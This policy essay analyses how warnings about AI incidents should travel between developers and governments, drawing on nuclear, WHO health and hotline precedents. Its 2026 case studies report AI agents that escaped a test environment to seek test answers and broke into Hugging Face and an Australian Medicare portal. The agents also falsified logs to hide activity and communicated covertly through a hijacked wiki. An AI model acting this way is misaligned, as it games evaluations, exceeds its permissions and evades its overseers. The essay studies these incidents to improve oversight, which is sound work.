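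With a pre-harm trigger, the official instead asks whether the weights have left the developer's control and whether this model, stripped of its safeguards, would give an attacker significant help. The developer can answer the first question from its logs and the second from tests it ran before release. If both answers are yes, the warning goes out that night. It can follow the pattern of Article 5 and include the time and destination of the copying, the suspected method, what the model can do, and a digital fingerprint that hosting companies can use to recognise the file. The country where the server is located can then try to freeze the server before the thieves make more copies. If the suspected theft turns out to be a badly labelled backup, the government can say so in a second message, as Japan did at midday.

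This kind of warning carries a risk that nuclear warnings don't, because it reveals that a copy of a leading American model is outside its developer's control, and several governments would like to have one. The sender would be sensible to contact the country with the server first and to give others only what they need to protect themselves. The risk is still a poor reason to stay silent, since the thieves may already be offering the file for sale.

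The phrase "significant help" could also cause the same problem as "safety significance", because developers could decide after a theft that their model was not dangerous enough to count. That judgement has to be on record beforehand, so a government could require each developer to state, before it begins to use a new model, whether losing the weights would count. The statement would fit naturally in Ortega's national security case.

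The nuclear rules suggest that a binding duty works best for a short list of conditions that a tired official can check without asking a minister, and that everything else can stay voluntary, as in Article 3. Washington and Beijing both accepted the nuclear duty, though neither would let a court rule on it, which gives some force to the objection that they will never accept a duty for AI. Both also made the voluntary promises about weapons that India was prepared to rely on. They could make matching public promises about the three conditions while they negotiate the rest of their channel.

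## Whether warnings reach governments in time: the AI incidents of 2026

The benefit of a duty to notify depends on what companies and governments do without one. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company and an Australian government website, and neither American nor Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report either case. The two incidents therefore give some idea of how quickly warnings arrive when sending them is voluntary.

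### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computers, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents running on these models got out of the test environment and looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. They got into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and copied four private code repositories.

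| Date | Who knew what | Who spoke publicly | Which government knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face's staff found an intruder at about the time the attack ended; OpenAI did not know its agents were responsible | Nobody | None on record |
| 16 July | Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it, but not which model they used | Hugging Face | Law enforcement agencies, from Hugging Face |
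| 20 July | OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face | Nobody | No new notice on record |
| 21 July | OpenAI's role became public | OpenAI | Any government that read the post; a White House adviser had been briefed by 23 July |
| 26 August | Outsiders learned that OpenAI had missed warning signs since May | OpenAI and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research | US lawmakers had asked for a briefing on 31 July |

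From 16 to 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each knew part of what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later wrote that the company had suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a conference talk by OpenAI, dates this contact to 16 July.

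On 20 July OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among their agents' files and contacted the company again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so one exchange between the two security teams was enough to identify the source. Hugging Face's findings also meant that OpenAI could not have kept its role secret for long. Its disclosure the next day is therefore weaker evidence of what companies do when nobody else can discover their involvement.

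The US government seems to have first heard about the attack from the victim, Hugging Face. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI alerted the bureau. The FBI declined to comment, and OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" without naming them. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026) reports that a White House official said on 23 July that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed, but doesn't say when or by whom. When The National (2026) asked whether OpenAI had informed federal authorities, the FBI declined to comment, and neither OpenAI nor the national cyber director's office replied before publication.

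OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions outside security experts, a software supplier and Hugging Face, but no government office. Herbosch reports that OpenAI did tell the EU's AI Office about the attack. Ten days after the public disclosure, the chairman and senior Democrat of a US House cybersecurity subcommittee were still asking for a briefing. They relied on press reports and OpenAI's blog for the facts in their letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

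The independent review doesn't fill this gap. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, 2026), a period that ended before anyone at OpenAI had to decide whom to tell.

### The Medicare portal

The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. An agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from a health institute's website. It then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The fullest account of what followed is in almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them as a timeline.

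| Date | What happened | Who in the Australian government knew |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent broke into the portal | Nobody |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the case | Nobody |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | Nobody until the next afternoon |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline | The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency |
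| 19 September | The responsible minister's staff told other ministers' offices | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cyber coordinator |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York | The public |

The warning reached the government 84 days after the access, going by the dates most reports use, or 83 days if both dates are in Australian time. That delay had two parts with different causes, and there was a further delay after the email arrived.

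OpenAI did not know about the breach for up to 55 days, and found it only when it reviewed old training runs after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. No reporting deadline would have shortened this delay, because OpenAI could not report a breach it hadn't noticed.

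OpenAI then knew about the breach for at least 29 days without telling Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". In the meantime, the portal stayed online with a flaw that somebody else could have used. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not raise the breach when he met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles on 1 September, according to reporting by The Guardian Australia summarised in HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*.

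The last nine days were mostly Australia's responsibility. OpenAI had written to an address for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They opened the email after almost 36 hours, and a weekend followed. The email described a "security vulnerability", which may be why the agency handled it like any other tip and rated the impact as low. The AI Safety Institute was told only after a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had contacted it. The adviser suggested contacting the institute early the next week, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

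A point of contact like the one the nuclear convention requires would have saved most of those nine days. Kwon told the hearing that the company needed to use "all the right channels" so that a warning reaches several parts of a government. But a company can only do this if each government publishes a number and decides who gets called next; otherwise, OpenAI's mistake is easy to repeat.

Information Age's timeline doesn't show any US government office being involved before the Australian prime minister's office heard about the breach. OpenAI's staff in San Francisco and Australia dealt directly with Australian agencies. The intelligence agency didn't help arrange a call with the San Francisco team until 17 September, and the call was set for 22 September. Nobody has said that US officials knew of the breach before the Australian government did. A direct message from company to victim is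 faster than one that passes through two governments, and it's probably enough for a minor breach. It would be less adequate if the agent had got into a power grid, because an Australian minister would then want the US government's assurance that no attack was under way.

Ministers also risked losing control of the public announcement. On 18 September staff noticed news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were "ready for disclosure", and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. The agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about Medicare without Australia's consent. If OpenAI had published six business days after its email, the story would have appeared on 18 September, one day before the prime minister's office heard about it. Six business days is a reasonable wait for the public if the government is told on the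 first day.

### What companies disclose without a duty

OpenAI was more open after these two cases. By October it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon also promised the company would immediately notify anyone affected by a breach, and said it was reviewing tests back to November 2025. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins at three outside organisations during its tests on 30 July, Meta made a disclosure on 5 August, and Google made one in September. Anthropic told the Sydney inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites.

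OpenAI stayed silent for longer about another incident, in which no hacked company held evidence that would soon have exposed it. Its agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and passed messages to one another in roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it, and unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff.

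The wiki case also shows that a duty to report does not guarantee a prompt report. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, but a Commission spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The article says the EU's deadlines are poorly suited to incidents in which nothing was stolen and nobody was measurably hurt. It adds that the duty applies only once a model is on the market, but the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

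American law has a similar gap. California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in identical terms, according to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it meets all of them. They argue that the law should not make deception a condition for reporting, because officials would need a report to find out whether a model was deceptive. Congress has passed no incident reporting law, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes.

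### Twenty-four hours, 72 hours or 15 days

The proposals and laws described earlier mostly give developers 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days to report an incident. In the two cases, when the period starts often matters more than how long it lasts. The table counts calendar days and treats OpenAI's public post of 21 July as its notice to governments in the Hugging Face case, because no earlier notice has a published date.

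| When the clock starts | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face: OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server (5 July) | Missed | Missed | Missed by a day |
| Hugging Face: the attack begins (11 July) | Missed | Missed | Met |
| Hugging Face: a new alert reveals unexpected agent behaviour (19 July) | Missed by a day | Met | Met |
| Hugging Face: OpenAI links the attack to its agents (20 July) | Met | Met | Met |
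| Medicare: the agent breaks in (18 June) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Medicare: OpenAI has recorded the case (12 August) | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Medicare: OpenAI is satisfied that it has the facts (10 September) | Met | Met | Met |

In the Medicare case, the result depends on when the clock starts, not on the length of the deadline. OpenAI misses every version of the deadline if the clock starts when it recorded the case, but meets every version if the clock starts when the company feels sure of its facts. The last row assumes a date of 10 September for the second starting point because OpenAI has not said when it became sure. The problem with such a rule is that it lets a company decide when an incident is confirmed, and therefore when its deadline begins.

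If a 24-hour reporting deadline had run from the event, OpenAI would have missed it on 12 July without knowing that it had anything to report. Such a strict rule might push companies to monitor their agents better, but it would not have produced an earlier warning in this case.

That leaves suspicion, but it is hard to say what should count as one. OpenAI had plenty of warning signs. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led responders to agents in a hacking test, but the responders advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over the server that supplied their software. It took the server offline and reported the flaw to the supplier the next day, then resumed the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging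 Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

Gomez and colleagues propose a condition for reporting, that an AI system has evaded its developer's control, which could have been met in late May. Even a 15-day deadline would then have passed a month before the attack. The report could not have named Hugging Face as the target, but an official might have asked why the tests were still running.

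Such a rule would also produce many reports. People familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. A more workable starting point might be when staff have evidence that an agent has reached an outside system without permission. They can check this in their logs without settling whether the agent was deceptive or what the damage was. But the logs may not always be reliable. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the nearly 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

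Arnold and Llerena think events like the Hugging Face attack may allow slower reporting, with only a simple notice at first where speed would hinder containment. Even that notice should go out quickly, because other people may need to check their systems. A week after its first post, OpenAI (2026) added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services during the attack. It did not shut down the last known copy from the family of models involved until 29 July.

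### How the three camps can read these cases

A few incidents cannot show how often companies stay silent, because undisclosed incidents are not counted. The two main cases involve the same company, and what it learned from the first led it to the second. Neither caused grave harm, so no minister had to choose between warning a rival government and protecting a secret. The cases provide a good deal of evidence about developers but little about whether governments warn each other, because no government is known to have held information that another urgently needed.

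The incidents of 2026 give the most support to national reporting laws, because the longest delays arose inside OpenAI. Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a requirement. But up to 55 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew anything, so a law that required companies to report incidents but not to monitor their agents would not have prevented most of the delay.

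Supporters of Truby's plan can point out that Australia is rich and has a capable intelligence agency and an AI safety institute, yet the first notice it received went to a public inbox. A poorer country might not have opened the email. But a UN coordinator would not have known anything before OpenAI did, so it could have helped Australia only in September, by making sure the message reached someone who could act on it.

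A direct line between Washington and Beijing would not have carried either warning, because no Chinese system was involved. Supporters of the line can reply that 84 days of silence would have been riskier if the agent had broken into a Chinese health portal instead. Triolo's proposed trigger, unauthorised access by an AI agent, would have covered both incidents. Experts told VOA before the November meeting that even an initial exchange of information about recent incidents would be a useful sign. The two governments could start by sending each other a message like the Medicare email on a Friday night and timing how long it takes to reach someone who is allowed to act.

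## Who may speak and who declares an emergency: the health regulations

Within nine days of OpenAI's email about Medicare, at least six Australian offices knew of the breach, and any of them could have made a statement. Authorising a single spokesperson would have ruled out six versions of the event. But a single spokesperson can be slow, badly informed or under orders to keep quiet, which leaves the public uninformed.

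Governments have already argued over who may speak and who declares an emergency in an epidemic. Under the International Health Regulations, which they adopted in 2005 and which took effect in 2007, one office in each country speaks for the state to the World Health Organization (WHO), anyone may send WHO information, and WHO's Director-General alone declares an emergency.

### How a health warning reaches WHO

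WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text of the regulations. Each state must have a focal point, an office that WHO can reach at all times. It sends urgent messages on the state's behalf and gathers information from hospitals, border posts and other ministries. WHO gives every state the full list of contacts, and states must confirm their own details each year, so warnings should reach the right office promptly.

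The British focal point is the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA). Its *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* says that the agency can be reached at any hour and leads in assessing events across the UK. It works with the health authorities of the part affected, so Scottish officials would help to assess an outbreak in Glasgow. The agency must notify WHO only of potential international emergencies, but the protocol encourages it to discuss lesser events too.

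A state must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event. A government could delay notification by prolonging the assessment, much as OpenAI waited for more facts about Medicare. The regulations limit this delay by requiring every state to build the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A warning should therefore reach WHO within three days of the national authorities hearing of the event.

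States must also be able to notice outbreaks, so local health services need the capacity to detect disease or death above the level expected for the time and place. AI rules have no such foundation, which Gomez and colleagues consider a basic weakness. They argue that a trigger depends on agreed definitions, and that both depend on data that somebody collects.

Officials use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations to decide whether the state must notify WHO of an event. Notification is automatic for an unusual or unexpected case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events of possible international concern, including those of unknown cause, officials answer four questions, and the state must notify WHO if at least two answers are yes. Officials must always answer these questions for events involving certain listed diseases, including Ebola.

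The 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) is a good worked example. The case figures are for 16 May and come from Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026).

| Question in Annex 2 | What officials knew | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in Ituri province; at least four health workers dead; no approved vaccine for this strain, Bundibugyo | Yes |
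| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Unusual clusters of deaths, but in a province that had a major Ebola outbreak in 2018–19 | Probably |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Two confirmed cases in Kampala, Uganda, among travellers from the DRC | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Earlier Ebola outbreaks had led to restrictions | Yes |

Two yeses are enough to require notification, so nobody had to settle the debatable second question. A few sick nurses would probably have met the test even without the 80 deaths, because the annex gives cases among health workers as an example of high impact and people in Ituri travel a lot. A request for information from foreign officials or international media also counts as a yes to the fourth question, so it gives a government one of the two yeses needed.

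### Reports that come from somebody else

WHO may also act on reports from doctors, journalists or other countries. It assesses each report and asks the government concerned to verify it. Within 24 hours, the government must at least acknowledge the request and send what it knows about the event. A state that finds an imported case should also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. Uganda had a duty to report the Kampala patients whether or not the DRC had said anything.

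The regulations give informants little protection. WHO must share the information it receives with states and may keep the source confidential "only where it is duly justified". A hospital doctor who is likely to be visited by the police for writing to WHO has no guarantee that its staff will consider this a good enough reason for confidentiality.

WHO is more discreet with information from governments. It generally doesn't share what a state has told it with other states until one of several conditions applies, such as the Director-General declaring an emergency, WHO confirming international spread, or the state being unable to contain the disease. It must consult the state before sharing but does not need its consent. If a government turns down WHO's help in assessing an event and the risk is great enough, WHO should tell other states what it knows, though until 2024 the text said only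 that it "may". WHO can then publish the information if other accounts are already public and people need an authoritative one.

Governments fear issuing health warnings partly because they can lose trade as a result. After South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A state whose restrictions delay travellers or goods by more than 24 hours must normally give WHO its health reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the state to reconsider but cannot overrule it. A government that reports a runaway AI model would similarly worry that other countries will block its companies' services. An AI protocol could at least require those countries to give reasons.

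### The power to declare an emergency

The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern". This means an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. He first consults the affected states. If they agree that the event is an emergency, he asks an Emergency Committee of outside experts which measures to recommend. If they have not agreed within 48 hours, the committee also advises him on whether there is an emergency, but he makes the final decision. The affected states can put their case to the committee but cannot delay its meeting.

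Tedros has used this freedom. In July 2022 he declared an emergency over mpox after the committee had split nine to six against it. On 17 May 2026 he declared one over Ebola despite "significant uncertainties" about the number of infections and how far they had spread, as WAM's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in Congo, Uganda a global public health emergity* (2026) reports. He did so before the committee had met, according to dpa-AFX's *Ebola Outbreak In Central Africa Declared International Emergency*. The Ituri authorities had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, so he was acting largely on suspicion. Truby's definition of an AI emergency would require whoever declares one to do the same.

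A declaration compels little action. The recommendations that follow are non-binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. In May, WHO asked neighbouring countries to prepare laboratories and response teams, and advised against border closures because travellers would switch to informal crossings that are harder to monitor. The outbreak was still growing on 2 July, according to Global Issues' *Taking the world's temperature* (2026).

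### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

The regulations owe much of their present form to SARS. By 2003, the earlier version, from 1969, covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report a new kind of pneumonia. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong province in November 2002. WHO heard rumours on 10 February 2003, and China reported 305 cases and five deaths the next day. In April a retired military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists that Beijing's hospitals had far more patients than the government admitted, and the health minister lost his job soon afterwards. SARS killed 774 people. The 2005 text was extended to cover diseases of any origin and allows WHO to use reports from people like Jiang.

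In 2014 WHO was slow to declare an emergency over Ebola. It announced an outbreak in Guinea on 23 March, and by June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières was calling the epidemic out of control. WHO declared an emergency only on 8 August, after nearly 1,000 deaths. In 2015 a review panel chaired by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam GB, criticised the delay and found that WHO's leaders had lacked independence and courage in the early months. It suggested an intermediate level of alert that the Director-General could announce without declaring a global emergency.

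COVID-19 tested the regulations at every stage, from the first warning to the declaration of an emergency. On 30 December 2019 Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat about patients with what looked like SARS. WHO picked up public reports of the pneumonia cases on 31 December and asked China about them on 1 January. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline in the regulations. On the same day the police made Li sign a reprimand for spreading rumours. WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's Director-General, declared one on 30 January.

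In its 2021 report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria by the committee's first meeting, which would make the declaration about a week late. It was at least as critical of the many governments that then waited through February to see what would happen. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks at once, without a government's approval.

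In these cases the doctors closest to the patients often knew more than the office entitled to speak, and the person entitled to declare an emergency sometimes waited too long. But late declarations were not the only problem. Governments lost weeks in February 2020 because they mostly did not act on a declaration that had already been made.

### Whether a focal point needs a minister's permission

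Under the regulations, the focal point sends messages on the state's behalf, but there is no rule on who within the government has to approve them. A duty officer can therefore be available day and night, as required, and still be unable to send a warning until the minister's office opens.

A WHO review committee that examined how the regulations had worked during COVID-19 recognised the problem. In 2021 it advised states to change their laws where necessary so that focal points have the authority to do their job, and to make them senior enough to deal with other ministries. This advice implies that focal points did not generally have such authority. It is hard to find out how many warnings have been late because an official was waiting for a signature, since unsent messages are mostly confidential.

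Under the 2024 amendments, each state must also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the country applies the regulations. It can be the same body as the focal point or a separate one. WHO's *Nomination of technical focal points* (2025) asks states to tell all the relevant domestic bodies how the two will work together. If Australia had done this for AI, the AI Safety Institute would have known beforehand who was going to call it. But a second office can also add another step that a warning has to go through.

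### A higher alarm and an absent member

The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for most states, and a year later for four that had rejected an earlier change. They added a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing emergency level. To qualify, a communicable disease must need rapid action by whole governments, and must either have spread widely, overwhelmed health systems and caused substantial disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. The 2026 Ebola outbreak did not qualify. Member states turned down a proposed "early action alert" for events that are not yet emergencies, although Stocking's panel had suggested something similar.

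AI governance needs the lower level of alarm more than the higher one. Officials will tend to wait if they can only say nothing or declare the highest level of emergency. A duty officer who learns that a model has been stolen will find it easier to send an "alert", as Gomez and colleagues use the word, than to announce a world emergency.

The United States has rejected the amendments and says it left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), a report in a Canadian outlet hostile to WHO. CNA's *Ebola and hantavirus outbreaks sign of our 'dangerous' times* (2026) reported that WHO had not confirmed the withdrawal by May. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave if it paid what it owed. It has since left about 260 million dollars unpaid. Diplomats broadly preferred to leave the matter vague.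 Rejecting the amendments doesn't by itself release the country from the older rules, but the regulations don't expressly cover a party that leaves WHO.

The United States still belongs to the Pan American Health Organization, WHO's branch for the Americas, so American disease data reaches an international body. In November 2026 that organisation reviewed American laboratory evidence and withdrew the country's measles-free status, according to unnamed sources cited in *US loses measles-free status after continued spread of the disease, WSJ reports* (2026). This is somewhat encouraging for Truby's plan, which has to survive American hostility to the UN. A government that leaves a global body may keep reporting to a regional one, so overlapping memberships are worth having.

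### Who would do these jobs for AI

The focal point for AI should be an office that is already staffed at night, which in many countries means the national cyber centre. A safety institute knows more about models but may have nobody on duty at weekends. Whichever office a government chooses needs a standing written instruction to send a first warning, without asking a minister, when any of a few listed conditions is met. The three conditions that Gomez and colleagues propose for immediate escalation would suit this list well, since any one of them would be enough to trigger a warning, just as a single case of smallpox requires notification under Annex 2.

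The four questions do not work well for AI incidents. The Medicare breach did little damage, but it was unusual, and an American company's agent had already crossed a border, so two of the four answers would be yes. The same is true of a great many incidents, because agents work over the internet and most of what they do wrong is new. Formal notifications about all of them would make the urgent ones hard to pick out. For AI, notification should require a yes to the question about serious impact, including what the agent could still reach, and a yes to at least one other question.

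It is less clear who should declare an AI emergency, or whether anybody should. Two governments with a direct line can warn each other without a declaration. Truby's plan would need someone to tell all the other governments to convene, and none of the UN offices that might supply his coordinator has the standing of a WHO Director-General. WHO's experience favours one person who can act despite a divided committee, as Tedros did over mpox. It also suggests giving that person a deadline, because in 2014 nothing forced WHO to decide. The 48 hours the regulations allow for consulting affected states would be too long for AI agents that can cross several networks in an afternoon. Two or three hours might be realistic if the experts have agreed to be on call.

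A declaration of this kind would also carry risks that a health declaration mostly does not. Hospitals and banks might switch off AI systems that were working normally, and customters might rush to withdraw cash. That is a good reason to keep warnings between governments separate from the public declaration, so that fear of causing alarm delays only the declaration.

### What staff, institutes and researchers may say

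Li's reprimand is the best argument against a rule that only the authorised office may speak. Only the focal point should speak for the state, but others should be allowed to report facts. The following division applies this idea to AI.

| Speaker | May say without anyone's approval | Should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's employee | What the logs contain and what the agents could reach, to the company's duty officer and, if the company does nothing, to the focal point | Advice to the public; claims about a foreign state's intentions |
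| Safety institute | What the model can do and whether a countermeasure is likely to work, to the focal point and response teams | Who is to blame; whether the government will retaliate |
| Independent researcher | What they found and how, to the victim and any country's focal point; publicly, a version without details that help attackers | Statements in the name of a government or company |
| Focal point | The formal notification, corrections to it and replies to other focal points | The declaration of an emergency |
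| Head of government or a delegate | The declaration at home and assurances to other governments | Technical claims that engineers have not checked |

Employees are the hardest group to fit into these rules, because their employer may want them to keep quiet, as some OpenAI employees said theirs did about the hijacked wiki. If a focal point accepted reports from individuals, these employees could go to it before calling a journalist. The focal point should keep their names confidential by default, which reverses the health regulations' rule, and ask the company for verification within 24 hours. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, but verification deals with most of these, provided that the focal point does not alert other countries on the basis of a tip alone.

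A safety institute may know that a model is dangerous because the developer let its staff test it in confidence. If the institute needs the developer's permission to describe the model's abilities to a response team, the developer can block the disclosure when it is most urgent. The access agreement should therefore allow disclosure to the focal point in an emergency.

Researchers need freedom to publish because they find problems that companies miss or withhold. They can still be asked to wait a few days while the victim fixes a vulnerability. If the victim and the focal point both ignore them, the case for waiting weakens each day.

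### One spokesperson or several

The British government lets many people speak but controls what they say. The Government Communication Service's operating model has three levels. For a local flood or rail accident, the lead department's communications director is in command, with sign-off from the prime minister's office. In a serious emergency, such as a terrorist attack, the prime minister's communications director sets the strategic direction and the Cabinet Office coordinates departments. In a catastrophe, such as a nationwide power failure, the government's most senior communications official directly commands delivery across departments. That level calls for a media and press team of 54 people working in shifts, with a senior desk of two approving the messages.

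The model's obvious strength for AI is that a department must be responsible for each risk on the national register before an emergency happens. It also keeps the prime minister's office involved at every level, which makes sense for advice to millions of people but would be a poor arrangement for a first warning to another country. In health, the UK already separates public advice from international warnings, since UKHSA has the authority to communicate with WHO directly.

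Having a single office approve messages in one country doesn't prevent a neighbouring country from giving different advice. NATO's *A Practical Guide to Public Information during a Crisis*, also known as the Budapest Guidelines, describes how, after Chernobyl, people could eat potatoes on one side of a border while the authorities banned them a few kilometres away, because the two countries had different limits for radioactivity. In another example, one country tells a village to stay indoors while the other evacuates the next village, because only one of them has enough shelters. People in border areas follow both countries' news and may conclude that somebody is lying.

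The guide recommends that the authorities involved share an online platform with press releases, background information and a list of common questions. All partners should agree to give the same answer to the same question, which the guide calls a "one-voice information policy". Where countries have good reasons to act differently, they should explain them often and in detail. This advice is based on practitioners' experience, not controlled tests, but it takes little effort to follow. In the example of the two countries whose card payments have failed, one government might tell people to withdraw cash and the other might tell them to stay away from cash machines. The governments could agree on a sentence explaining that the fault has reached the machines in only one country.

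The guide also warns that the official spokesperson is not always the right messenger. During the English riots of 2011, emergency services in the West Midlands worked through faith leaders, sports clubs and other groups they had long been in contact with, and the guide credits them with damping down a lot of potential trouble. In an AI emergency, patients would probably believe their own hospital about whether to come in, and customers might trust their bank more than a minister. These organisations can use their own words as long as they get the facts from the same source, so the approving desk has to send them the facts before the press conference starts.

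## Which channels stay open and can be trusted: hotlines, emergency telecommunications and public alerts

A hospital or bank can repeat the authorities' facts only if it receives them and its staff believe they are genuine. Warnings between governments must also arrive and be believed, and an AI emergency could prevent both. The agents causing the emergency may be inside the networks that carry the warnings, and software can now imitate a minister's voice from a short recording. In July 2025 the US State Department told its embassies that somebody had used AI to pose as Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages to three foreign ministers. Crisis hotlines, however, have mostly failed because nobody answered genuine calls.

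### The Moscow-Washington link

The Cold War hotline carried text, although films show it as a red telephone. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that created it provided for telegraph terminals in Washington and Moscow, and these printed each message on paper. The main circuit was a telegraph wire through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, according to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. If the wire failed, operators had to switch promptly to a radio circuit, which Reuters says ran through Tangier. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, so each side translated the messages it received.

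Both ends encrypted their messages with keys punched on paper tape. Each government made the tapes for its own outgoing messages, and the receiving government's embassy delivered copies to the other end. American tapes, for example, reached Moscow through the Soviet embassy in Washington. Because the keys were delivered by hand, a message that decoded into sensible text had almost certainly come from the other government.

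Each side promised to keep the link running continuously and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government. Ruhl recounts that leaders used it during the Six-Day War of 1967 and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In 1984 the two governments agreed to add facsimile machines, which the U.S. State Department valued for sending maps and charts. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports dozens of uses and notes that the designers chose text to give leaders time to read and think. In an AI emergency, text would also prevent impersonation by voice cloning and let a duty officer copy a list of server addresses without mishearing it.

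### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

A line reserved for heads of government is of little use for everyday business. The United States and the Soviet Union therefore each opened a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in April 1988, under an agreement signed the previous September (U.S. State Department, *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*). The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Defence Ministry. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had wanted the centres to help manage incidents such as nuclear terrorism, but the governments limited them to passing on notifications required by other agreements, starting with missile launches, and anything else either side chose to send as a gesture of good will.

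The U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how the American end works. An agency drafts a notification, a watch officer checks that it follows the agreed format, and the centre sends it in English. Each type of notification has standard wording in a standard order, so translation is quick and sometimes done by computer. When an urgent message arrives, the officer telephones the military and intelligence agencies before circulating the written version. Staff cover the day in three eight-hour shifts, and a Russian speaker is always on duty.

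Operators in the United States and Russia test the line with each other every two hours, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023). TIME reported that the American centre has two back-up sites and that its lines to Russia use both satellites and undersea cables. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think the notification formats matter as much as the equipment, because they make each notification "in essence preauthorized", so the officer does not have to find a superior willing to pick up the phone.

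On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage instead used the centre to tell Russia that the rising US military alert level was not directed at it.

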